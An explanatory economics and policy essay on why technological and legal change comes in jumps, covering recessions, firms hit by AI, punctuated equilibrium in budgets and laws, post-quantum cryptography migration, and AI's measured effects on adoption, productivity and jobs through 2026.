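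Hershbein and Kahn (2016), in *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?*, looked for more direct signs of new technology. They used nearly 100 million online job ads from 2007 and from 2010 to 2015 to compare American cities that lost many jobs in the 2007–09 recession with cities that lost fewer. In hard-hit cities, ads became about 5 percentage points (16%) more likely to require education and experience, and 2 to 3 points more likely to require cognitive and computer skills.

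Most of the increase in job requirements remained in 2015, when local unemployment and other measures had largely returned to normal. Employers can be choosier when many people are out of work, but that would explain only a temporary rise. Businesses in hard-hit cities also adopted more personal computers than businesses elsewhere, and the firms that invested most were more likely to have raised their requirements. This is good evidence that some employers changed how they worked.

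The evidence that they replaced people is weaker. Factory workers and other routine manual workers permanently lost jobs in hard-hit cities. But clerks and other routine office workers did not lose jobs relative to those in other cities, and their wages rose slightly. Their occupations remained but required more skill. Job ads also show what employers ask for rather than whom they hire, and the data omit 2008 and 2009, the two worst years.

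*Is Modern Technology Responsible for Jobless Recoveries?* (Graetz and Michaels, 2017) examined 71 recessions in 17 countries between 1970 and 2011, with data on 28 industries in each country. Employment in the United States recovered more slowly from recessions after 1985 than before, but in the other countries it did not recover significantly more slowly. Nor did jobs there recover more slowly in industries with more routine work or more work that robots could do. Those countries had similar computers and had also lost middle-skill jobs, so technology alone can't fully explain the slower job recoveries in the United States.

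Jaimovich and Siu replied in their revised paper with data from 14 European countries. Before 1990, employment in the year after a recession grew on average by 1.44 times the amount lost. After 1990 it shrank further, by 0.73 times the loss, even though output recovered about as strongly as before. The results varied enormously around these averages, and this test doesn't show whether the missing jobs were routine ones. Graetz and Michaels had only annual data on industries, which could blur changes within particular occupations. The evidence that job losses are concentrated in recessions is therefore solid for the United States, but the pattern is unproven as a general rule. Differences in unions, unemployment benefits or the ease of dismissing workers could explain why the same technology had different effects.

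### Do triggers cause change or only date it?

If a trigger only brings forward a change that was coming anyway, places it missed should eventually catch up with places it hit. In Hershbein and Kahn's data, they had not caught up by 2015, six years after the recession ended. This rules out a lag of a year or two, but not a longer one.

Past growth gives another way to estimate how much the pandemic mattered. *The Evolution of Working from Home* (Barrero et al., 2023) reports that the American rate of working from home in 2023 was four times that of 2019 and ten times that of the mid-1990s. The rate therefore grew about 2.5-fold in the 24 years before the pandemic. At that pace, another fourfold rise would have taken roughly 36 years. Most people working in 2020 would have retired by then, so for them the pandemic in effect caused the change, even if it would eventually have happened anyway.

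The timing of a change also affects how much harm it does. The Upjohn Institute's *Do recessions accelerate the adoption of technology and offshoring?* cites Hershbein and Kahn's point that a sudden change can make many workers' skills obsolete at once, whereas a gradual one leaves fewer people to retrain at any given time.

### Firms hit by AI

A company's share price can collapse long before its revenue does. A simple formula for the value of a company whose profit grows at a constant rate is:

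value = next year's profit / (r − g)

Suppose a company earns a profit of 10, investors require a 9% return, and they expect profit to grow by 4% a year. The company is worth 200. If investors come to expect flat profit, its value falls by 44% to 111, even though it has not lost any customers. If they expect profit to shrink by 5% a year, it is worth 71.

Chegg, which sells homework help to students by subscription, has lost both revenue and market value. In May 2023 its chief executive told investors that ChatGPT was affecting new customer growth, and the shares fell 48% in a day. Revenue in the quarter it had just reported was down only 7% from a year earlier. The large declines in revenue came later, as third-quarter results show.

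| Third quarter | Revenue ($ million) | Change on the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 164.7 | |
| 2023 | 157.9 | −4% |
| 2024 | 136.6 | −13% |
| 2025 | 77.7 | −43% |
| 2026 | 46.5 | −40% |

EconoTimes' *Chegg Projects Fourth-Quarter Revenue of $38 Million to $40 Million* (2026) attributes the latest fall to weaker traffic on Chegg's site. Students can ask a chatbot instead, but Chegg has also blamed the AI-written answers that Google places above its search results, and sued Google over them in 2025. The steep part of the decline may therefore be due as much to a change in how students found Chegg as to chatbots.

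Chegg's accounts also show that a company can cut its fixed costs if it has time. StockStory's *Chegg (NYSE:CHGG) Surprises With Q2 CY2026 Sales But Stock Drops* (2026) reports that second-quarter sales fell 50.7%, to $51.85 million, while the operating margin improved from −13.8% to −6.1%. Chegg avoided a financial collapse by becoming a much smaller company, and those figures imply that it cut its operating costs by about 54% in a year.

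Investors feared the same for other education companies. Shares in Pearson, a British publisher of textbooks and exams, fell about 15% on the day of Chegg's collapse, but by early 2025 they had more than recovered. The market was broadly right about Chegg and, at least for those two years, wrong about Pearson. Investors could not have told from the falls in share price which company would recover.

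Shares in software and data companies fell similarly sharply in early February 2026, days after Anthropic released add-ons that let its Claude Cowork agent do legal and other office work. On 3 February, shares in Thomson Reuters, which sells legal research and news, fell about 16%, and shares in its rival RELX fell about 14%. Both companies reported that month that their revenue had grown in 2025. Their customers buy subscriptions, often for several years, so any loss of business would have taken time to affect sales. The falls are evidence that investors lowered their expectations of future profits, not that AI had already taken customers.

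A company can also lose its users without losing its income. Stack Overflow is a website where programmers answer one another's questions. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity there fell by about 25% relative to similar sites whose users had less access to ChatGPT or less use for it, according to a 2024 study by Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs. By the end of 2025 programmers were posting a few thousand new questions a month, down from around 200,000 at the site's peak, although the decline began years before ChatGPT. The company behind the site kept earning money by selling businesses a private version of its software.

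The discussion site Reddit is a milder example. Its advertising revenue rose 54% to $847 million in the third quarter of 2026, even as daily users stalled (Rijo, *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall*, 2026). In October, visits from search engines were falling by more than a million a week, and the audience that advertisers pay to reach could shrink by a tenth or more in the fourth quarter. AI answers in search results are a plausible cause, but a change in how Google ranks websites could have the same effect.

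## Why do laws and public institutions change in jumps?

New laws helped Rupert Murdoch move his newspapers to Wapping, but laws often stay the same for decades and then change within months. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones gave the best-known explanation in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). They called this pattern punctuated equilibrium, borrowing the term from palaeontologists, who used it for species that barely change for long periods and then evolve quickly.

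### Limited attention and many vetoes

A legislature can deal seriously with only a few subjects at a time. It leaves the rest to committees, agencies and interest groups that know the subject and mostly benefit from the current arrangement. Problems in these areas can build up for years. If an event then draws wider attention, outsiders join the argument and take it to courts or committees that these groups don't control.

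American nuclear power followed this course. In the 1950s a small circle of officials, scientists and companies set nuclear policy, and most press coverage was favourable. Critics later took their safety concerns to the courts and state regulators, and after 1978 utilities ordered no new reactors for about thirty years. Rising costs and weak demand for electricity also contributed to the halt in orders.

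Jones and Baumgartner's *A Model of Choice for Public Policy* (2005) extended the theory into a general model of "disproportionate information processing", in which governments ignore most signals of trouble and then respond strongly to a few.

Veto points, the people or bodies that can each block a change, add to the delay. Suppose a bill needs the consent of five bodies, and each has a 60% chance of agreeing in a given year. If they decide independently, the bill has an 8% chance of passing that year (0.6^5). If a scandal raises each body's chance of agreeing to 90%, the bill's chance rises to 59%. Politicians watch one another, so their decisions are not independent, but a moderate shift in opinion can still greatly change the outcome.

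### The distribution of budget changes

The main test of the theory uses yearly changes in public budgets. Suppose events move a programme's ideal budget up or down each year, with a standard deviation of 5%. One government adjusts fully every year, so its changes follow a bell curve. Another leaves its budget unchanged until the gap between the actual and ideal budgets reaches 15%, then closes it all at once.

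Researchers often compare such patterns by their kurtosis, which is higher when extreme values are more common:

kurtosis = average of (change − mean change)⁴ / (variance of changes)²

| | Adjusts every year | Waits for a 15% gap |
|---|---|---|
| Years with a change of less than 1% | 16% | 92% |
| Average time between changes of 15% or more | 370 years | 13 years |
| Kurtosis | 3 | About 14 |

Both governments face the same events, and the variance of their budget changes is the same. Only the delay differs.

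Real budgets look more like the second column. Tiny changes and very large ones are both more common than a bell curve allows, and moderate changes are rarer. Baumgartner (2012) argues that a single process can produce the whole range, from routine adjustments to major reforms. Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues (2009), in *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets*, found the pattern in many Western democracies. They think its general form probably comes from the way people and organisations process information, while its strength depends on each country's institutions. American data on elections, lawmaking and stock returns have the same shape. It is more extreme in institutions where collective decisions take more effort, as one would expect if obstacles to action cause the jumps.

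The pattern can have other causes. If budget changes have a standard deviation of 2% in half of a government's programmes and 10% in the other half, the combined kurtosis is 5.6, even though the changes in each programme follow a bell curve. The exact shape of the distribution is also uncertain. Jones and colleagues described it as a power law, in which the chance of a change larger than x falls in proportion to a fixed power of x. A power law is a straight line on a chart with logarithmic scales, but several other distributions are nearly straight too. Jones later co-wrote a warning about this, summarised in *Why Log-Log Plots Mislead* (Fatke, Breunig and Jones, 2020). Workman and Thomas (2024) describe a continuing debate over how to measure the extremes. The evidence that budgets change in jumps is strong, but budget totals alone can't establish that built-up pressure causes the jumps.

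### Policy windows

John Kingdon, another American political scientist, explained the timing of reforms in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He described three largely independent "streams". Officials come to see some condition as a problem, specialists work out proposals, and elections and public opinion change what politicians are willing to do. A major reform becomes likely when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide. Kingdon called such an opportunity a policy window. Some windows open on schedule, as when a law expires, while others open after a disaster. They usually close quickly, so a group that starts drafting its proposal after the disaster may be too late.

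### Thalidomide and the 1962 drug law

In December 1959 Senator Estes Kefauver opened hearings on the American drug industry, mainly because of its high prices. A 1938 law required companies to show only that a new drug was safe. Kefauver's bill of April 1961 would have made them prove that new drugs also worked, and would have limited their patents. Drug makers and the American Medical Association opposed it, and in June 1962 a Senate committee weakened it after a meeting that nobody had told Kefauver about.

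Meanwhile thalidomide, a sedative that many women took for morning sickness, had caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children worldwide. Its German maker withdrew it in November 1961. Few American women had taken it, because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had refused to approve it without better evidence of safety. On 15 July 1962 the Washington Post put her story on its front page. The Senate passed a stronger version of the bill by 78 votes to 0 on 23 August, and President Kennedy signed the final law on 10 October. After more than two years of hearings and resistance, the law was in place less than three months after the Post's story.

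The new law did not closely fit the disaster that prompted it. Kelsey had kept thalidomide off the market using the 1938 safety rules, but the most important new requirement was proof that drugs worked. That requirement was in the law because Kefauver's staff had already written it. The disaster did lead Congress to add a rule on patients' consent to experimental drugs. Congress dropped Kefauver's proposed limits on patents, the part closest to his original complaint about prices.

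The 1938 law had a similar history. Its supporters introduced the first version in 1933 and made little progress until late 1937, when a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 Americans. Congress passed the law the following June.

### Post-quantum cryptography

The replacement of the internet's cryptography is a current example. Public-key cryptography lets computers agree on a secret key over an open network and check each other's digital signatures. Its security depends on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a reasonable time. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could solve the most widely used of these problems. Post-quantum cryptography uses different problems that should be hard for both kinds of computer.

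The US National Institute of Standards and Technology finished its first three post-quantum cryptography standards in August 2024, after eight years of work. Its announcement (NIST, 2024) urged administrators to start using them immediately because full adoption would take time.

Delaying the switch to new encryption can do harm even before anyone can break the old codes, because spies can store encrypted data now and read it later. Under a rule usually credited to the cryptographer Michele Mosca, some secrets will leak if x + y is greater than z, where x is how many years the data must stay secret, y is how many years migration takes and z is how many years remain until the old codes can be broken. If x = 10, y = 5 and z = 12, an organisation that starts migrating today exposes three years' worth of data, and each year of delay adds another year's worth.

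Many organisations delayed anyway. *Nearly half of enterprises have no one leading PQC migration* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a survey by the security company Axiad in which 46% of organisations had no single person in charge of the change. About half had never formally checked whether their public-facing systems supported the new key exchange, although 75% said they kept an up-to-date inventory of their cryptography. Axiad has an interest in these answers because its customers face these problems. *Post-quantum migration exposes what CIOs can’t see or change* (Kerner, 2026) reports that vulnerable cryptography is hard to find in old systems and in those that outside suppliers control.

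The lag was much shorter for key exchange than for signatures. Cloudflare's *The post-quantum EO is an important milestone* (2026) reports that over two-thirds of browser traffic to its network, which serves many websites, used post-quantum key exchange in June 2026. Post-quantum signatures had barely got beyond pilots. A few companies can turn on post-quantum key exchange for millions of users, but signatures need coordinated upgrades to browsers, servers and the authorities that issue certificates.

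Events then moved quickly.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2022 | A presidential memorandum sets a federal target of 2035 |
| 13 August 2024 | NIST publishes the finished standards |
| April 2026 | Cloudflare moves its own target to 2029 after advances in quantum computing |
| 22 June 2026 | President Trump orders federal agencies to convert their most sensitive systems by the end of 2030 for key exchange and 2031 for signatures |
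| By 2 December 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI, testing unreleased models, separately find weaknesses in cryptography now in use and tell the US government |
| 2 December 2026 | The National Security Agency (NSA) urges faster migration |
| 5 December 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI announce their findings and their own faster timetable |

The government knew of the weaknesses before the public did, and the NSA acted three days before the companies' announcement. NSA (2026) cited the companies' private disclosures alongside the older worry about quantum computers. Anthropic (2026), in the joint statement with OpenAI, confirmed that the agency meant these findings. Both companies moved their migration forward from "several years out" to the first half of 2027. They withheld their methods and also the dates of discovery, without which outsiders can't tell how long the government took to respond.

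Early coverage in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) instead linked the advisory to papers that Anthropic had published that week on the mathematics behind two of the *new* standards. The companies said in their statement that the papers were unrelated. The papers reported no practical attack but left Anthropic slightly less confident in the two standards over the long run. That is a reason to build systems whose cryptography is easy to replace again.

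The AI findings made the problem more urgent, but AI did not start the acceleration. The White House's June order, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), cited quantum computers as the reason for its deadlines and did not mention AI. Those deadlines were four to five years earlier than the 2035 target (The Hacker News, 2026). Otto also notes that a rule requiring quantum-resistant products in new purchases for national security systems was already due to take effect on 1 January 2027. In Kingdon's terms, the proposal was ready and one policy window was already scheduled.

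So far, the change in December has mostly been to plans and advice. Eight large technology companies backed the government's guidance in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), but the binding federal deadlines are still those set in June. American officials saw no immediate and widespread threat, and Britain's cybersecurity agency advised most users to take a measured approach. The R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026) points out that the NSA's urgent list of steps begins with an inventory. An organisation that doesn't know where its cryptography is can't replace it in a month.

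### A conference that changed its rules within a year

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, rewrote its rules for 2027 because of AI. Its program committee explains in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each author may now submit at most five papers. Submissions are public, carry their authors' names, and must include a video of an author explaining the work. Authors and reviewers may use AI.

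The committee could act quickly because few others could block its decisions. It sets the rules for only one conference and had a yearly deadline. It also called the changes experimental, so a later committee can drop them. Submissions still roughly doubled under the new rules, from about 800 in previous years to 1,665 on the conference's public list in November 2026, although there might have been even more without the limit of five.

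### Calls for AI governance

Governments and AI companies also called for broader controls on AI in late 2026, but this has not yet led to binding rules. On 9 November six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The agreement has no deadlines or common limits on risk, and neither the United States nor China signed it (The Next Web, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, 2026). Two weeks later the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework within a year (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026).

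Unlike in cryptography, these efforts to limit AI have no agreed proposal. On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders suggested that companies limit how far AI may exceed human ability, and measure this by how well a model predicts text. Within days, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that companies could easily game that measure. A global agreement also needs the consent of each rival government.

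Binding rules can still come quickly where one body already has the power to make them. In November the US Commerce Department began to require licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply substantial computing power to Chinese companies, and it did so without a treaty or a new law. It is also far too early to say that the broader calls have failed, since Kefauver had no law a month after he opened his hearings either.

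### Can anyone predict the jumps?

Abrupt policy changes are much easier to recognise afterwards than to predict. After a law passes, a historian can always find a problem, a proposal and some political will. If a bill fails, the historian can say the will was missing. The theory makes a testable prediction only if someone measures political will before the vote.

Few people could have known beforehand which of two similar mass shootings in the United States would lead to a federal gun law. In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. Most Americans supported wider background checks in polls, but a Senate proposal for them got 54 votes in April 2013, six short of the number it needed to proceed. In May 2022 a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers in Uvalde, Texas, and Congress passed a narrower gun law about a month later.

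It is often easier to predict what a reform will contain than when it will happen. Kefauver's bill was already public in early 1962, and the post-quantum standards have been public since August 2024. But many ready proposals never become law, so a list of them shows only which reforms are possible.

Predicting when a large change will happen would require measuring the pressure for it. In the budget example, a government with a 14% gap has a 42% chance of making a large change the next year, compared with 0.3% for a government with no gap, though both budgets may have been flat for the past decade. Outside such examples, people disagree about the ideal policy, so nobody can measure the gap directly.

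## How much economic change has AI produced by the end of 2026?

AI has clearly raised American investment and some prices, but its effects on productivity and employment are still small and hard to separate from other causes. Federal Reserve staff reached that conclusion in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence. They did most of the analysis in June 2026, so it cannot account for the models released that autumn.

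AI's capabilities are far ahead of its economic effects. By late 2026 the strongest models could often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI had also solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize.

### How many firms use AI?

Estimates of the share of firms using AI in 2026 range from about a quarter to nearly nine in ten, mainly because surveyors ask different people different questions. The Census Bureau runs the broadest American survey, which it sends to 200,000 businesses every two weeks. According to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's compilation of the results, 25.0% of businesses with employees had used AI in the two weeks to 1 November 2026.

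*The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) describes two changes to the wording of the Census question on AI use. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked whether a business used AI in "producing goods or services", and about 10% said yes. It then asked about "any of its business functions", and the share rose to about 17%. Since October 2026, because of an executive order, the form has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". The national figure was 24.6% just before that change and 24.2% just after, so the new name has not obviously confused people.

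Under the middle wording, AI use rose from 17.3% to 24.6% in less than eleven months. That matches a logistic curve with a growth rate of about 0.5 a year, assuming every firm eventually adopts AI. Firms have predicted their own adoption well. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, reports that around the start of the year firms expected use to reach 22% within six months. In July it was just under 22%.

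Larger firms use AI more. Willison's averages for the twelve weeks to early October are 40.7% for firms with at least 250 employees and between 21% and 24% for each size group below 50. A few months of data are weak evidence of a trend. In September 2025 a widely shared chart based on the same survey gave the false impression that use was falling at large firms.

Other sources count adoption more generously.

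- St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026. The data come from customers of the payments company Ramp, which are not a random sample of American firms, and any payment counts.
- Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, asked nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries whether their firms used AI.
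- Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, report a survey by the consultancy McKinsey. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, points out that 36% of its respondents work at organisations with revenue above $1 billion.

In Britain, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *AI adoption survey 2026*, published in October 2026, found that 32% of firms with five or more staff used AI, up from 16% a year earlier. The Next Web's *UK businesses have tripled their AI adoption* reports that a separate Office for National Statistics survey, which covers firms with at least ten staff, showed adoption rising from 12% in 2023 to 35% in June 2026.

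| Source | Who answered, and when | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Census survey | Businesses with employees, two weeks to 1 November 2026 | Any business function in the past two weeks | 25.0% |
| US Census survey, weighted by employment | Same population, November 2025 to January 2026 | Same | 32% |
| Ramp payments | Ramp's business customers, September 2026 | Any payment for AI that month | 55.9% |
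| Yotzov and colleagues | Executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia, November 2025 to January 2026 | The firm currently uses AI | 69% |
| McKinsey | 1,719 respondents in 97 countries, May to June 2026 | Regular use in at least one function | Nearly 90% |
| UK government | Firms with 5 or more staff, January to April 2026 | At least one AI technology | 32% |
| ONS | Firms with 10 or more staff, June 2026 | At least one AI technology | 35% |

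Only the Census and Ramp figures reach into the autumn of 2026, and neither covers the models that came out in November.

AI use within these firms is mostly light. More than two-thirds of the executives in the four-country survey used AI themselves in a typical week, but average use was 1.5 hours. British adopters in the ONS survey used an average of only 1.6 AI technologies. Just 14% of businesses in the government survey thought AI tools were of high or critical importance to their operations (Ingham, 2026, *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds*). Two-thirds of adopters said limited skills or understanding held them back, and 65% of non-adopters saw no clear business case.

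Heavier use of AI is growing mainly at large organisations. In McKinsey's survey, 40% of respondents at organisations with revenue above $1 billion said they were deploying AI agents widely, up from 27% a year earlier. The share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%.

### Investment and prices

The most visible economic effect so far comes from building AI rather than using it. 金融界's *美联储论文揭示AI繁荣背后现实落差* (2026), a Chinese news report on the Federal Reserve review, puts planned investment in American data centres at more than $1 trillion. AI companies' sales also make up a noticeable part of the software industry's output, according to Carollo and colleagues.

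The boost to GDP has been much smaller than these sums suggest. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) uses the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate that the construction boom raised American GDP by only about 0.3%. The effect was small because American firms import most of the equipment. When a company imports a $100,000 server, investment rises by $100,000 and net exports fall by the same amount, so GDP does not change.

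The rise in AI share prices had a larger effect than data-centre construction, because it made households richer and they spent more. Together the two raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points, though Furman notes that these estimates come from a single model. The gains came entirely from spending and would have occurred even if the data centres had stood idle. If share prices fell back and construction stopped, the model predicts that GDP would fall and unemployment would rise by roughly the same amounts.

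AI has also affected consumer prices. Data centres have driven up the price of memory chips, and software prices have risen, possibly because vendors have added AI features. Carollo and colleagues judge these increases large enough to raise headline inflation. Android Authority reported in December 2026 that the market researcher IDC expects the average smartphone to cost about 29% more in 2026 than in 2025 because memory is scarce. AI could eventually lower prices by making firms more efficient, but the Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) found no evidence of that by August.

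### Productivity

American productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but Carollo and colleagues attribute most of the rise to causes that predate the spread of generative AI. They still expect large and lasting gains later. Furman thinks a small boost from AI has begun to appear but calls the signs debatable.

A rough calculation shows why national productivity figures can't settle how much AI has changed the economy. Suppose workers got 25% more done in the 6.3% of American work hours that AI assisted in the second quarter of 2026, and that those hours were as valuable as any others. Output per hour across the economy would be about 1.6% higher than without AI. That is less than half a percentage point a year over the three and a half years since ChatGPT's release, and productivity growth often varies by more than that from one year to the next for reasons unrelated to AI.

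The national accounts have no separate line for AI, so *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) compares industries instead. In its main model, AI was associated with higher productivity and lower use of other inputs, but the result was less robust in an alternative model.

Firms' own reports are also mixed. In the four-country survey, 89% of executives said AI had not affected sales per employee over the past three years, and 11% reported an effect. In the British government survey, half of the firms that had adopted AI reported a modest rise in productivity. Only 32% of firms had adopted it, so those reporting a rise made up 16% of all firms, which is close to the 11% in the four-country survey. On costs, 64% of British adopters had seen no immediate change, 24% a reduction and 9% an increase.

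The economist Torsten Slok argues that AI has brought no financial return to large American companies outside technology. *AI's anti-change agents* (Peck, 2026) reports his evidence that revenue per worker and profit margins have been flat at S&P 500 companies outside the seven biggest technology firms. This is a fair argument against claims of a boom in profits, but it is weaker evidence about productivity, because competition can force firms to pass savings on to customers through lower prices. Some of the firms may also be making the uncounted investments behind a productivity J-curve, though flat figures alone can't confirm this.

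Executives expect larger productivity gains from AI over the next three years than they have seen over the last three. On average, they predicted that AI would raise productivity at their firms by 1.4%, or by 2.25% in the United States. Even the American figure is only about 0.75 percentage points a year, less than the increase in productivity growth during the computer boom of the late 1990s. The executives know their own firms, but they made these predictions by January 2026, and a survey of existing firms leaves out new firms that AI makes possible.

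### Employment

Few firms say that AI has changed how many people they employ. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the Census Bureau asked firms how AI had affected their total employment over the previous six months. AI had increased it at 2.3% of firms and decreased it at 2.0%, while 95.7% reported no change (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). The answers were almost the same two years earlier. In the British ONS survey, 4% of firms that used AI said it had reduced their headcount.

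Questions like these can miss a slow change in hiring, because a firm that replaces only some of the people who leave may not attribute that to AI. The answers also count firms rather than jobs, so one large employer could cut more jobs than many small firms add. Two groups of economists have therefore used records of individual workers, and their results differ.

In the May 2025 version of *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or hours in any of 11 Danish occupations that chatbots might affect, including accounting, teaching and software development. They could rule out average effects larger than 1%, although users reported saving about 3% of their working time. They surveyed 25,000 workers in late 2023 and 2024 and linked the answers to official records of earnings and hours. They then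 compared workers whose employers encouraged chatbot use with workers whose employers did not, before and after ChatGPT's release.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied payroll records for millions of American workers up to July 2025. The August 2025 version of their paper, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, reports that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. Older workers in the same occupations saw no similar fall. The researchers compared jobs within the same firm in the same month, which removes the effect of any shock that hits all of a firm's workers equally.

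It can't remove a shock that fell mainly on junior staff in exposed jobs. Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose in 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared. "Exposed" also describes what AI could do in an occupation, not whether a given employer used it. The Danish study is stronger on this point because it measured actual use and employers' policies. But if AI led all employers to hire fewer graduates, including those that did not encourage chatbots, the Danish comparison would miss that effect.

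Both results could be correct. If people aged 22 to 25 make up 7% of an occupation, a 13% fall in their number reduces its total employment by only 0.9%. A study that follows people already in work provides little evidence about graduates who never got a first job. Denmark may also differ from the United States.

Other evidence does not show which of them is right. Carollo and colleagues accept that AI has had some effect on early-career workers and a few narrow occupations. A Brookings review calls the evidence inconclusive and says it is too early to claim that AI has harmed particular groups. Highfill and Samuels even found, in their main model, that AI was associated with a shift towards younger and less educated workers. Neither of the two studies of individual workers can show the effects of the models of late 2026. The Danish surveys ended before AI agents were in common use, and the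 American payroll data ended when agents had only begun to spread.

Executives and employees also disagree about how AI will affect future employment. The executives in the four-country survey expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7% over three years, equivalent to about 1.75 million jobs. American employees, asked the same question, expected a rise of 0.5%.

### Software, the industry furthest along

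Software developers began using generative AI earlier than most workers. From 2022, tools such as GitHub Copilot suggested the next few lines as a programmer typed, but the programmer still wrote the program and accepted or rejected each suggestion. In 2025, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex made delegation practical. A programmer could describe a change, and the agent would edit the files, run the tests and return finished work. By mid-2026, about 20% of organisations in McKinsey's survey, and 31% of the large ones, were deploying coding agents widely.

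The evidence on output from the first period is positive but imprecise. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Kevin Cui and colleagues combined three trials at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, in which nearly 5,000 developers got access to Copilot at different times. Access raised the number of completed tasks by about 26%. Simone Daniotti and colleagues estimated that AI wrote 29% of American programmers' new Python functions by the end of 2024 but raised their output by only 3.6%. The share of code that AI writes is therefore a poor measure of how much more software people produce.

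METR, an organisation that tests AI models, ran a trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced developers working on software projects they knew well. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. When METR repeated the experiment later that year, the returning developers appeared to take about 18% less time with AI, but the margin of error included no effect. Many developers left out tasks they did not want to do without AI, which probably made the measured benefit too small. Both trials are too old to show how fast developers work with the agents of late 2026.

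The obstacles have moved from writing code to the steps around it. Suppose a team writes 100 changes a week and its reviewers can check 120. If AI doubles the team's output to 200, it finishes only 20% more, and 80 unchecked changes pile up every week. Faros AI, which sells tools for managing engineers, published data in 2025 that showed a similar pattern. Developers on teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more changes, but reviews took 91% longer. Faros found no clear improvement in company-wide performance.

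Automated testing can ease the problem by checking many changes without a human reader. But someone has to decide what to test for, and passing the tests does not guarantee that customers want the product. One consultant told Peck that AI had made it faster to write code but not to work out what to do with it. If writing code takes a third of a developer's week and AI makes it instant, output can rise by at most half until the other work speeds up.

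Demand sets another limit. If AI lets each developer produce 50% more, employment stays the same only if customers want 50% more software. One sign that demand can grow is that 32% of respondents to McKinsey's survey said their organisations had decided not to buy some software because they could build it themselves. Those decisions give the organisations' own programmers more work but reduce software vendors' revenue. Building software in-house may also make the gains from AI harder to measure, because American statisticians value software that firms write for themselves at what it cost to produce.

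In the Census survey on jobs, at least 92% of firms reported no change in employment in every sector except information, which includes software publishers. In payroll data, the number of American software developers aged 22 to 25 also fell by nearly 20% between late 2022 and July 2025, though the technology industry's hiring boom and bust affected this group most.

### Health care as a comparison

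Health care is slightly ahead of the wider economy by the usual measure of adoption, the share of businesses using AI. In the Census survey for the two weeks to 4 October 2026, 27.6% of health care and social assistance businesses had used AI, compared with 24.6% of all businesses. That lead is shrinking, however, and Kent Applied reports that nursing and residential care facilities use AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient services.

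The larger difference from software is how much work people hand over to AI. Radiology was an early candidate for automation, and in 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said medical schools should stop training radiologists. Regulators have since cleared hundreds of AI products for reading scans. But in 2025 American training programmes offered a record number of diagnostic radiology places, Deena Mousa reported in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. She cited a study in which radiologists spent only about a third of their time interpreting images. They also talk to patients and other doctors, supervise examinations and teach.

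A programmer can test an AI agent's work in minutes and undo a bad change, but a missed tumour may go undetected for years, and somebody is legally responsible for it. Doctors therefore check the AI's reading of a scan themselves, which takes up much of the time it could save. Liability also limits the gains from AI in banking. Rob Hornby, joint chief executive of the consultancy AlixPartners, told Peck that firms which might be liable for an AI agent's mistakes are stopping the work.

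## Will AI's own abilities shorten the lag?

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write that they expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, even if developers could speed up AI research without limit. People who expect faster change reply that AI, unlike an electric motor, can help fit itself into a business.

### The case for slow diffusion

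Narayanan and Kapoor argue that companies have to move carefully wherever mistakes are dangerous. The game-playing program AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after only a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better driving let companies collect more realistic data. But their improvement took more than two decades, because safety concerns limited how far companies could expand each round of testing.

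Good results in testing may also not carry over to real use. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases when outside researchers checked it at a hospital.

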